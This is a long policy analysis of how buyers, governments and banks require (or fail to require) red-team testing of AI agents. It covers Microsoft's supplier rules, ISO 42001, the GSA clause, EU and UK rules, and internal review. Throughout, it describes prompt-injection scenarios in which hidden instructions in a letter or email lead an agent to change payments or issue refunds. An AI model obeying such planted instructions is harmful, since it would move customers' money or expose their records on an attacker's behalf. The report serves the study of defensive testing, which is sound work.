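Schellman matched 17 of Microsoft's 18 requirements to the ISO 42001 standard. The exception was red-teaming, for which it wrote "no mapping to ISO 42001". Because Schellman sells ISO 42001 certification, it had an incentive to find a match, so this is unusually credible evidence from a seller.

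Schellman adds, however, that a good risk assessment would benefit from red-team results, and that the standard tells organisations to document a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". A company could make a red-team test one of those requirements, and the auditor could then check whether the company follows its own rule, but a company with no such rule could hold the same certificate.

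The certificate therefore provides little evidence about whether a particular attack would work. A company that manages AI well can still release a vulnerable agent, because its testers may miss an attack or its managers may knowingly accept the risk. Microsoft gives customers a document on Copilot's alignment with the standard, which lists each control and describes how the company's practices meet it. Customers can learn from it who is responsible for what, but they would also need test results to find out how often a hidden instruction gets through.

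Because of this gap, versions 10 and 11 checked red-teaming least where Microsoft considered the risk greatest. Assessors had to review the supplier's evidence of red-teaming under Section K, but a supplier with a certificate could skip that assessment, and suppliers with sensitive uses had to have the certificate. Unless Microsoft asked for more, it might have only those suppliers' word that they had done any red-teaming. Version 12 ended this mismatch by dropping the red-teaming requirement.

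AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, instead requires recurring adversarial tests. These suit products that change often because they may reveal that a new underlying model has undone earlier hardening, whereas a management certificate can remain valid after such a change. The tests' value depends on the attacks the testers try, so a buyer would want to see the version tested, the share of attempts that succeeded and the results after repairs. Microsoft's version 12 guide does not list AIUC-1 as accepted evidence for Section K, so a supplier that had passed such tests would still need an assessment or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to turn Green.

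### What a questionnaire can find out

Few buyers have the staff to run a programme like Microsoft's, so many send a security questionnaire. Some write their own, while others use a shared form that lets suppliers reuse their answers. Shared forms include the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire for AI, and HECVAT, which colleges and universities use.

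The same sorting works for any of these forms. Take three invented questions that a bank might ask about the support agent:

1. Do you have a process for testing your AI systems against attack?
2. Please attach your latest AI risk assessment.
3. When you last attacked the version we are buying, what did you try, how often did it succeed, and what happened when you repeated the attacks after your fixes?

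A supplier can answer "yes" to the first question if it has a policy, and its compliance officer can write the risk assessment needed for the second. It can truthfully answer the third only if it has run a test. The third question also takes the buyer the most work, because someone has to understand the reply. A bank with 2,000 suppliers can sort yes-or-no answers automatically but can probably read attack results for only a few dozen, so it could reserve the third question for agents that handle confidential data or can take actions.

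Buyers seem to prefer general standards. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Supply chain sprawl is rewriting security priorities*, respondents most often required suppliers to comply with frameworks such as ISO 27001 (the general information security standard), SOC 2 and those of NIST, the US standards institute. Security audits and attestations came next, and only a small share had no requirements. Some respondents reviewed a supplier only when they first took it on, which can leave gaps for years, and an AI supplier might replace its model several times in that period.

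### How many companies ask for tests

Help Net Security's *Pentesting is now central to CISO strategy* reports on a survey of 225 security leaders. Of these, 83% "now face formal requirements to demonstrate vendor security", and more than half require penetration tests and vulnerability reports from suppliers.

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, sponsored the survey. According to its press release, *Attackers Evolve Too Quickly to Maintain a Truly Resilient Security Posture* (2025), Emerald Research surveyed senior security staff at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. The results therefore leave out small firms and the largest buyers, such as Microsoft and the big banks.

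The release does not include the 83% figure or the survey question behind it. In Help Net Security's wording, the respondents themselves must show that their vendors are secure. The demand could come from a regulator, a customer or their own board, and "formal requirements" could mean anything from an annual audit to one line in a contract. The figure is decent evidence that security leaders feel pressure to check their suppliers, but it covers vendors in general and doesn't show how many of these leaders ask AI suppliers for red-teaming.

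The figure for penetration tests is no clearer. Cobalt's release gives 58% as the share that "require third-party pentest reports to validate software security". This could refer to software they buy, software they build, or both. Cobalt's other publications suggest that fewer buyers insist on tests:

- In Cobalt's *Why Software Supply Chain Security Is a Systemic Risk to Business*, only 40% of organisations require penetration tests from their software vendors, and 49% rely on reviewing test results as a key form of assurance.
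- Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, reports a Cobalt survey of 450 security professionals in which 86% deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing.

With 225 respondents, the 58% has a margin of error of about six points, so the gap between it and the 40% probably comes mostly from different questions or samples. The 86% is easier to reconcile with the others, because a company may demand a report from its main suppliers and still install a minor tool without one. If the 58% and the 86% described the same companies, at least 44% of them would do both. Cobalt also has a reason to publish both high and low figures, since a high figure suggests that everyone else is already testing and a low one suggests a dangerous gap.

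Together, these surveys suggest that roughly half of mid-sized companies require penetration tests from at least some software suppliers. Fewer probably require an attack on the AI itself, since a standard penetration test can leave the AI out, as the Barclays clause in the first section showed. Such a test is still useful for an AI product. Help Net Security reports that the most common flaws that penetration tests found in AI applications were old ones, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query.

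### What the demands cost suppliers

Microsoft makes suppliers pay for their own assessments. It gives no price, but says the cost depends on the scale and scope of the data processing. SC&H advertises that its service achieves compliance "in 60 days or less", presumably for clients that were already fairly well prepared. That would leave an existing supplier 30 of its 90 days to choose an assessor and agree terms. A company that has never had an AI management system may struggle to build one and get it certified within the 90 days, so it may have to pay for an assessment first even if it would prefer the certificate.

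Delay also costs a new supplier money. Suppose the support agent would earn its maker $600,000 a year in margin from Microsoft. A 60-day wait would postpone about $99,000 of that, which could be more than the assessment costs. If the contract runs for a fixed term from its start date, the supplier still gets the money later, but a start-up may not be able to wait.

Meeting buyers' requirements probably costs small suppliers more relative to their sales. A narrow assessment should cost less than a broad one, but some of the work is the same for every supplier. A company with eight employees still needs an incident plan, a risk assessment, a monitoring procedure and someone responsible for each. If that work costs $30,000, it would take 30% of the revenue from a $100,000 account and 0.3% of the revenue from a $10 million account.

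Section K tells suppliers to sign agreements with their AI vendors on data handling, confidentiality, intellectual property, liability and incident response. It also calls for explanations of how AI systems reach decisions, and encourages openness about model design and training data. As with flow-down clauses, a small company that deploys AI has little power to insist on these things from a large model developer.

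Suppliers can spread these costs if several customers accept the same proof. An SSPA assessment follows Microsoft's own template and covers only the supplier's work for Microsoft, so it is of little use elsewhere. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may satisfy Microsoft, a bank and a hospital, so a supplier with many customers has good reason to choose it even if it costs two or three times as much as one assessment. Suppliers might also be able to reuse test results. In Cobalt's survey, 74% of the security leaders thought that regular, documented penetration testing improves credibility with clients and can help in procurement, though this is only their opinion and a testing firm paid for the survey. A red-team report will be worth reusing only when buyers start to accept each other's choice of tester and attacks.

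## What do governments require when they buy AI?

The US federal government is a much larger customer than Microsoft, and many of its suppliers also sell to banks and hospitals. Its new purchasing clause for AI lets agencies test a supplier's system and requires the supplier to report changes that weaken the system's safeguards. However, the clause doesn't appear to require the supplier to attack its own system to test it. The UK has a voluntary code that calls for security testing.

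### The precedent of cybersecurity

In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Schoemaker (2024) argues for using government purchasing to improve AI security. In 2002, Congress told federal agencies to protect their information systems, including those run by contractors, and told NIST to write the standards. The government then put NIST's controls into its contracts. Companies that wanted the work had to adopt them, and often extended them to their commercial business. Schoemaker argues that this made the federal framework the "de facto standard" around the world, and that AI risk management could spread the same way.

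His main evidence is that the government awards more than $760 billion in contracts each year. Some of its suppliers, such as Microsoft and Google, also develop AI. But only $3.3 billion, or about 0.4% of the total, went to AI in 2022. AI's share has probably grown a lot since then, but the threat of losing federal business still works best on companies that sell the government many other things. A start-up whose only product is a support agent for banks could ignore that threat.

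The claim that government requirements made NIST's framework popular is less certain. Companies may have adopted it because it was free and they wanted a common checklist. Schoemaker relies on the views of members of Congress and industry leaders, and does not compare federal contractors with similar companies that had no federal business. His argument would be much stronger if contractors adopted the framework years before other companies, and the others followed mainly when they started selling to contractors.

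A company can also adopt a framework without being secure. The Department of Defense first let contractors attest to their own compliance, which proved unreliable. It then proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have required most suppliers to pass an outside audit to win a contract. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the burden, and the department's revised plan cut the number of vendors needing an audit by 65%, from 221,286 to 78,085.

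Schoemaker reports official estimates that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. Neither figure includes the cost of the security controls. He therefore recommends sorting AI systems by risk and paying for audits only where the risk justifies them. He would let outside auditors do much of the work but leave the final decision to the government.

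Schoemaker expected the AI rules to follow from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The purchasing rules that followed have had different priorities, mainly protecting government data and keeping AI models politically neutral.

### What the GSA clause requires

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies can buy through. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, covers large language models that handle government data. GSA issued the final text in late September 2026 and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October.

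GSA did this through a "class deviation", which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before it completes formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that a deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Officials can choose whether to add the new terms to existing contracts, so many of the government's current AI suppliers may not have the clause yet.

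Suppose the maker of the support agent sells a version to a federal benefits agency. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (2026), GSA's clause applies to chatbots, agents and similar products where the language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. The support agent would be covered. If the maker only used a chatbot internally to help write its code, the clause would normally not apply.

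The table lists the contractor's deadlines. Wiley describes the first, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post about using the clause as a model for private contracts, covers the others.

| Event | What the contractor must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A material violation of the clause | Notify the agency's contracting officer | 72 hours |
| A material change that weakens guardrails or makes outputs less truthful | Report the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects found | Seven calendar days after identifying the change |
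| The contractor replaces or withdraws a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one | At least 30 days of overlap for a major version, 15 for a minor one |
| An outside model provider withdraws a model | Pass on the notice and make best efforts to provide the replacement | Five business days after the provider's notice |

The 72-hour rule concerns breaches of the clause itself. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that hosting, support and maintenance companies may access government data only as far as the contract requires. If the support agent's maker found that its hosting company had accessed more than that, the maker would probably have to tell the agency within 72 hours. A prompt injection that exposed claimants' records would be harder to classify, because the maker would have to decide whether the attack had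 also put it in breach of the clause.

The seven-day rule is closer to security testing. A new model may follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored, which could count as a weakening of its guardrails. But as Zava points out, the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it after the new model is in use. The rule also gives contractors a reason not to test new versions by attacking them, because they would have to report the problems they found.

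The overlap between models makes this less of a problem, because the agency can test the new model before it loses the old one. A red team could repeat the attacks that worked last time and compare the results. But the contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide the overlap, and the agency has to do the testing. Zava argues that a buyer without its own tests gains nothing from the extra time.

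These requirements flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the language model and handle government data. The main contractor must use its best efforts to check them. To show compliance, it must produce its subcontract terms, its subcontractors' attestations and records of its checks. This evidence is mostly documents, and an agency reviewer could read all of it without learning whether anyone had tried to trick the AI agent.

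The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. This could help agencies test a product when the contractor's standard terms prohibit customers from probing it. The override may not help if the restriction comes from a model developer that has no contract with the agency, unless the contractor can get the developer to accept the same terms.

### Does the clause require red-teaming?

The clause probably does not require the contractor to red-team the system, hire an outside tester or reach a particular score against attacks. Wiley, Will and Zava describe the contractor's duties in some detail, and none of them mentions such a requirement. The clause does give the government the right to run its own tests.

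According to Will, the government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use of the model at any time. The list of factors does not explicitly include resistance to prompt injection, but it would fit under "safety" or "other factors". Zava adds that the government can run its benchmarks on the system as government users have configured it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this.

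Testing the deployed system is an advantage because the benefits agency could put a hostile instruction in a claimant's letter and see whether the agent changes a payment. The agency also doesn't have to rely on a report that the supplier chose and paid for. Because a supplier may not know what the tests will contain, it has some reason to harden the whole system.

An automated benchmark is still weaker than a good red team. It typically sends a fixed set of inputs and counts the failures, whereas a person can study a refusal and try something else. A supplier may also learn to pass a benchmark that the government uses repeatedly. More importantly, a right to test has no effect until an agency uses it, and the clause became mandatory less than two months ago. Agencies would need people who can design attacks on AI and interpret the results. In 2024, Schoemaker had already identified training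 federal purchasing staff as a difficulty.

GSA could check whether the right is working by publishing each year how many AI products agencies tested, how many tests found a serious weakness, and how many suppliers then fixed it. It could do this without naming a supplier or revealing an attack.

The clause could also help after an attack. Zava reports that, for AI agents, contractors must provide a summary of the intermediate steps, sources and routing decisions that the system records. If the support agent sent a payment to the wrong account, the summary might show that it had just read a letter containing a hidden instruction. According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but investigators may need only the order of events. Contractors have to summarize only what the system already records, and they can use an interim method if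 the required capability doesn't exist when they win the contract.

Contractors may still have to disclose how they test for political bias. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the government can request documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy. No comparable duty to disclose testing for prompt injection appears in these accounts.

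### How the clause changed

GSA published a first draft of its AI procurement rules in March 2026 and a second in June. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and defined "American AI Systems". It would have required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours and accept government benchmarking, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026).

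Industry objected to how much the draft clause covered. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, pointed out that the clause applied to contractors "using" AI to perform a contract. A cleaning company whose office software included an AI assistant might have had to comply. The coalition wanted GSA to limit the clause to AI that the government was paying for, and warned that the burden would drive away vendors and raise prices.

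GSA (2026) had told contractors that it would consider relevant comments but issue no formal response, so the revised draft was its reply. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions in the draft: contractors could withhold trade secrets from their documentation, would get notice and a chance to fix problems before a termination for cause, and would keep their existing data. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, also welcomed a move towards judging foreign ownership by risk.

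The June draft kept the government's testing powers. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes assessments that could come without warning and use benchmarks the contractor had not seen. These conditions make a test much harder to game, though they may seem unfair to suppliers.

GSA then held listening sessions and received more than 75 comments. Many were about who should be responsible when one company makes a model and another sells a product built on it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes two opposite complaints. Nvidia objected that the duties could fall on the publisher of an open model, who might never see government data and would have no way to comply. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it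 "irrational" to hold the platform responsible for a model it did not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

Both companies stood to gain from a narrower clause, but the difficulty they described is real. GSA could have met Palantir's objection by requiring a test of only the parts the contractor controls, as with the deployers that Microsoft's rules cover.

| | June draft | Final clause |
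|---|---|---|
| Contractors covered | Those that provide or use language models under a federal contract | Those that supply language-model products to the government |
| Flow-down | Depends on the subcontractor's role | Applies only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Checks on subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" to vet them |
| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | At any time |
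| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, with some references to the principles remaining |

The new flow-down rule matches Nvidia's proposal that duties should apply to whoever handles the agency's data. It also answers much of the objection about open models, since a publisher that only offers a model for download does not handle that data. GSA added an exception to the foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

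The new rule has a drawback for security. If the support agent's maker downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the model's publisher has no duty to say how it tested the model or which attacks still work. The maker can make up for this by testing the model itself, but the clause does not seem to require that either.

The final text also caps a contractor's share of the cost of shutting down a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, the cap slightly weakens the contractor's reason to test because it reduces its potential loss. The risk of suspension strengthens that reason, since losing the rest of the order could cost more than the shutdown.

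A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had tried to reduce duplicate burdens, clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. Most reactions to the final version expressed relief. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement, though he thought an official could still use the language on objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought some of the terms could still keep technology companies out of government work.

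The disputes in Will's reports are about data, open models, liability and political bias, and nobody is quoted objecting to compulsory red-teaming. This suggests that industry did not negotiate away such a requirement, and that GSA had probably never proposed a strong one. Requiring red-teaming now might not provoke the same opposition, particularly if the rule applied only to agents that handle sensitive data or can take actions. A good time to propose this would be when GSA turns the deviation into a formal rule, since it will have to invite public comments again.

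Companies can also avoid the clause by seeking government contracts outside GSA, which some warned during the consultation they might do. State and local governments buy separately, and some use their own forms, such as the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, which suppliers fill in themselves.

### Defence contracts and section 1513

Congress has asked the Department of Defense to add AI security to its own contract rules. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover tampering by adversaries, data poisoning and other supply-chain threats, theft or exposure of AI systems, risks from staff, and security monitoring. It should set stricter requirements where the risk is greater, much as Schoemaker recommended.

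Congress wants the department to write the framework into its contract rules and build on existing programmes such as CMMC. This could create a much stronger requirement than the GSA clause, because a contractor without a required CMMC status cannot win the contract. CMMC currently checks how well a contractor protects government information on its own systems. A company could pass even if its AI agent obeys any instruction hidden in an email, as long as its networks and accounts meet the standard.

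The act required the department to update Congress by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the finished framework. It is unclear whether the department met that date or how much progress it has made since. Section 1513 instructs the department, so contractors will have no new duties until the department adds the framework to its rules or to individual contracts.

The content of those rules will matter more than their link to CMMC. If the framework only requires a process, contractors could comply by submitting a document, as Microsoft's suppliers could under its old red-teaming rule. If it requires attack results, CMMC assessors will need different skills. Most know how to check access controls and network settings but may never have attacked a language model.

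The Pentagon has also used its purchasing power against a supplier's safeguards. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute in which the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. GSA has continued to do business with the company, and Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement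 with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies can get 40% off usage of Claude.

### The EU's law and the UK's voluntary code

The GSA clause and CMMC are conditions the government sets when it buys. The EU AI Act is a general law that applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, whoever their customers are, and regulators can fine companies that break it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or help to select job applicants. These systems must be accurate and robust, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information. The article does not prescribe red-teaming, but a provider would struggle to show that its system resists attacks without testing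 it against some.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A support agent that answers questions and refunds fees would probably not count as high-risk, but it would if the bank let it decide who gets a loan.

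Article 55 of the act explicitly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial tests and to protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They cover large model developers that a small supplier has little chance of influencing through a flow-down clause. But the tests focus on large-scale dangers from the model itself, so the bank won't learn from them whether its agent can be tricked into making a refund.

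European public bodies can add their own purchase conditions. The Commission has published model contract clauses for buying AI, and one version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The clauses are voluntary, but a city could put the robustness and cybersecurity terms into a contract now instead of waiting for the requirements to apply in December 2027.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles but is neither a law nor a purchase condition. One principle deals directly with testing. Developers should test every model and system for security before release, and the organisation that runs the system should test it again before deployment, with the developer's help. The code recommends independent testers with skills suited to the AI being tested. Developers should also treat a major update as a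 new version and repeat the security tests, which corresponds to level four on the five-level scale. For the support agent, the code would have the model's developer test the model, the agent's maker test the agent, and the bank test the agent again before launch.

ETSI, a European standards body, has based a standard, EN 304 223, on the code. Buyers can cite the standard in a contract, which would make the UK's advice binding on that supplier and save a small buyer from writing its own requirements. The people involved still have to decide which attacks to use and what failure rate is acceptable.

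## What happens when an AI project must pass its own company's review?

Under the UK code, the bank would run the last security test on the support agent before launch. The people who decide whether to run it work for the same company as the manager who wants the agent live by spring.

### From proposal to launch

Suppose the bank's customer service department wants to launch the agent. The department fills in a form describing the agent's purpose, the model it runs on, the data it reads and the actions it can take. The security team examines how an attacker could misuse the agent, and lawyers check the contract, privacy and what the agent may tell customers. A risk team that does not report to customer service then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

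Internal auditors usually check whether everyone else followed the bank's rules and kept evidence, and they report to the board instead of approving individual projects. But a team that expects auditors to ask for proof may treat them as another approval step.

The project can then go one of four ways:

- The team tests the agent, fixes what it finds and launches.
- The project stalls, because a reviewer refuses it or because nobody decides.
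- A senior manager grants an exemption, and the agent launches without the test or with a known weakness.
- Staff use the agent anyway, or turn to a public chatbot that does a similar job.

The same project may go through several of these outcomes. Customer service might wait four months, quietly try the agent in one call centre, and then get an exemption because the trial went well, but the bank's records would show only an approved launch.

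### The bank with 50 blocked projects

In *You can't firewall a conversation*, Casey describes a global bank that had more than 50 uses for AI in HR, procurement and cybersecurity but could not launch any of them because it could not prove to its internal auditors that they were safe. Red-teaming then gave the bank evidence of where data could leak, how people could abuse prompts and where its controls failed. The bank is using the findings to build custom security controls.

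Casey is vice-president for AI security at F5, which sells this kind of testing. The bank, which Casey does not name, is an F5 customer. Casey writes that the bank can now expand its use of AI with confidence, but does not say how many of the 50 uses have launched, how long they had waited or how many weaknesses the tests found.

The story is still plausible. Casey says the auditors objected to a lack of evidence rather than a known flaw, and a test is an obvious way to supply evidence. The bank also had a strong financial reason to pay for one. If each of the 50 uses saved the bank $100,000 a year (an invented figure), every year of delay would cost it $5 million.

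The case doesn't establish whether a cheaper document, such as a written risk assessment, would also have satisfied the auditors. If they had already rejected one, that would be good evidence that a strict internal review can lead to real testing. Without that detail, the case shows only that one bank bought tests while its projects were stuck.

### How much power the testers have

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a less positive account, based on interviews with 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found participants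 through social networks and then asked them to suggest others.

The participants worked more on harmful content, such as false or pornographic output, than on stolen data or hidden instructions. So the findings about authority and timing probably apply to the bank better than the findings about attack methods.

Testing usually came late. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it just before public release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and means missing the launch date. On the fifth day of one test, a participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

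Another participant tested weather-prediction software. Leaders at first liked the team's fake disaster reports, which they thought could promote the product on social media. Then the team got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The defenders couldn't fix this because the weakness was in the system's architecture. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking.

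The testers were rarely in a position to argue. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Company red-teamers usually had to negotiate with developers or clients over what to attack. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords that the company's AI should not use, and did not discuss harms beyond the list. If the bank tested its support agent this way, it would try thousands of forbidden words but never send the agent a payment that contains a hostile instruction.

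Outside requirements sometimes gave testers more influence. An app for trying on clothes and make-up at first fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, which put pressure on the company. But outside requirements could also prompt only limited effort. An engineer at an e-commerce company expected regulators to ignore all but the worst offenders, so the company would "aim to be the second least" on AI safety compliance.

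Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and people whose bosses had ignored them may have been more eager to talk. The researchers also did not count how many findings engineers fixed. The interviews are still good evidence that a company can run a real test and then suppress the result, which would not show up in a policy or a record of the test.

Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development. For the support agent, that would mean attacking a prototype while the refund tool is still easy to redesign. One participant cautioned that red-teamers who work closely with developers and know how they trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines. The bank could have insiders attack the early versions and bring in someone new before launch. Whoever runs that last test should report to someone who can delay the launch and whose bonus does not depend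 on it.

### Why projects stall

CrowdStrike's *Why AI Projects Stall and How CIOs Can Respond* (2026) describes a typical stall. A department proposes an AI tool, security raises concerns, lawyers ask new questions, compliance staff hesitate, and the project loses momentum. CrowdStrike blames review processes designed for software with predictable outputs. The company sells security products for AI, and it gives no figures for how many projects stall or for how long.

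Projects can stall even if no reviewer rejects them. Suppose that each month the bank's reviewers can complete 10 full reviews and departments submit 15 projects. The queue grows by five projects a month, so after a year 60 are waiting, and a new project will wait six months for its review to start.

Now suppose nine of the 15 monthly projects are simple enough for a short review that takes a tenth of the time. The month's work falls from 15 full reviews to the equivalent of 6.9, which leaves the reviewers time to clear the backlog. A bank in this position could greatly reduce its delays without testing its riskiest agents any less.

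A company can't tell whether its own reviews are the problem unless it records why each project is waiting. A project may be waiting for a reviewer, for an answer from its own team, or for engineers to fix a weakness. The first two are administrative delays, but getting weaknesses fixed is the purpose of the review, so a report that combines all three will make a useful review look like an obstacle. Casey's 50 blocked projects could have been waiting for any of these reasons.

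### Exemptions

An exemption can be sensible. If the red team finds that hidden instructions sometimes trigger refunds, the bank might launch the agent with refunds switched off while engineers work on the problem. A good exemption names the weakness, the manager who accepts it, the limits that apply in the meantime and the date it expires, rather than just recording that management "accepts the risk" with no end date.

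Some exemptions are formal, like the written agreement Barclays requires before a supplier leaves a serious weakness unfixed. The interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that companies also grant informal ones. A boss who tells testers to go easy on the defenders has waived part of the test, but nobody records this, so a count of approved exemptions would miss it.

A company's exemption register would still be worth publishing, or at least showing to the board. If 30 of 100 launches had an exemption and 25 of those exemptions were still open a year later, the review would mostly be producing compliance on paper. If 25 had been closed because engineers fixed the weakness, the exemptions would be serving the purpose managers usually give for them.

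### Does strict review cause shadow AI?

Strict review may not be what drives staff to unapproved AI tools, though people who want lighter review often argue that it is. CrowdStrike makes a version of this argument in its post, writing that employees experiment with public tools and teams run pilots without approval while reviews drag on. Slow reviews and unapproved use may well happen at the same time without one causing the other, since staff can open a chatbot in a browser without knowing that the company has a review.

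The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| What to look at | If strict review is the cause | If staff would use the tools anyway |
|---|---|---|
| When unapproved use starts | After a refusal or a long wait | Before anyone asks for approval |
| Who does it | Mostly staff with blocked requests | Mostly staff who never made a request |
| What happens when review gets faster | Unapproved use falls | Little changes |

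Unapproved use falls once a company provides a good chatbot of its own, but this common piece of evidence doesn't show whether slow reviews drove staff to unapproved tools. Staff who simply wanted a chatbot would switch to the official one either way.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026) offers some indirect evidence, summarising discussions among security leaders at three summits that drew hundreds of people in May and June 2026. The leaders reported that AI agents were arriving faster than their access and oversight systems could handle, and discussed how to govern agents built by employees outside technology departments. They saw the first requirement as an inventory of which agents exist, who created them, what they can access and what they are allowed to do.

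If a company does not know which agents its staff have built, many of those staff have probably never applied for approval, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. But the summary relies on handwritten notes of unattributed remarks, and the Cloud Security Alliance itself warns against reading it as a survey. Each explanation probably applies to different tools. An employee can paste an email into a public chatbot without anyone's help, but a team that has spent months preparing an agent and is then refused has a much stronger reason to bypass the review.

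Comparing shadow AI at strict and lenient companies could easily mislead. A company that requires no approval has no shadow AI by definition, however carelessly its staff behave. Some companies will also have tightened their reviews because they discovered unapproved tools, which would make strict reviews look like the cause. A better measure would be how much confidential data staff put into tools that have no contract protecting it. A large company could speed up reviews in some departments before others, in random order, and compare the departments on this measure.

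### What bank supervisors expect

A bank's reviewers also have to prepare for questions from its supervisors. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised the main US guidance on banks' models in April. The guidance covers how banks should test, validate and monitor models, but the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, even on the models it covers.

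Banks remain responsible for the AI that the agencies left out. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's vendor blog post *SR 26-2 lands*, banks should use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for such tools. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not because it needs no governance. The bank's internal review therefore has to set the standard for the support agent, and another bank's review may set a lower one.

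The OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Financial Express based on unnamed sources. The regulators also ask about client data, vendors, subcontractors, human oversight and "kill switches", but at the time of the report they were not yet telling banks what to do.

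State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The OCC (2026) has also posted a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in areas that include payments and customer service. It covers testing, cybersecurity, internal audit and independent challenge, and includes illustrative risk tiers. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said in October that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

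Singapore's written guidance goes further. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* summarises the November 2025 draft, in which MAS wanted banks to keep an inventory of their AI and to carry out an independent review and a cybersecurity review before launch. Testing would depend on how much harm the AI could do. The summary does not mention red-teaming, so a bank could perhaps have met the draft by measuring the accuracy of the support agent's answers and reviewing its network security.

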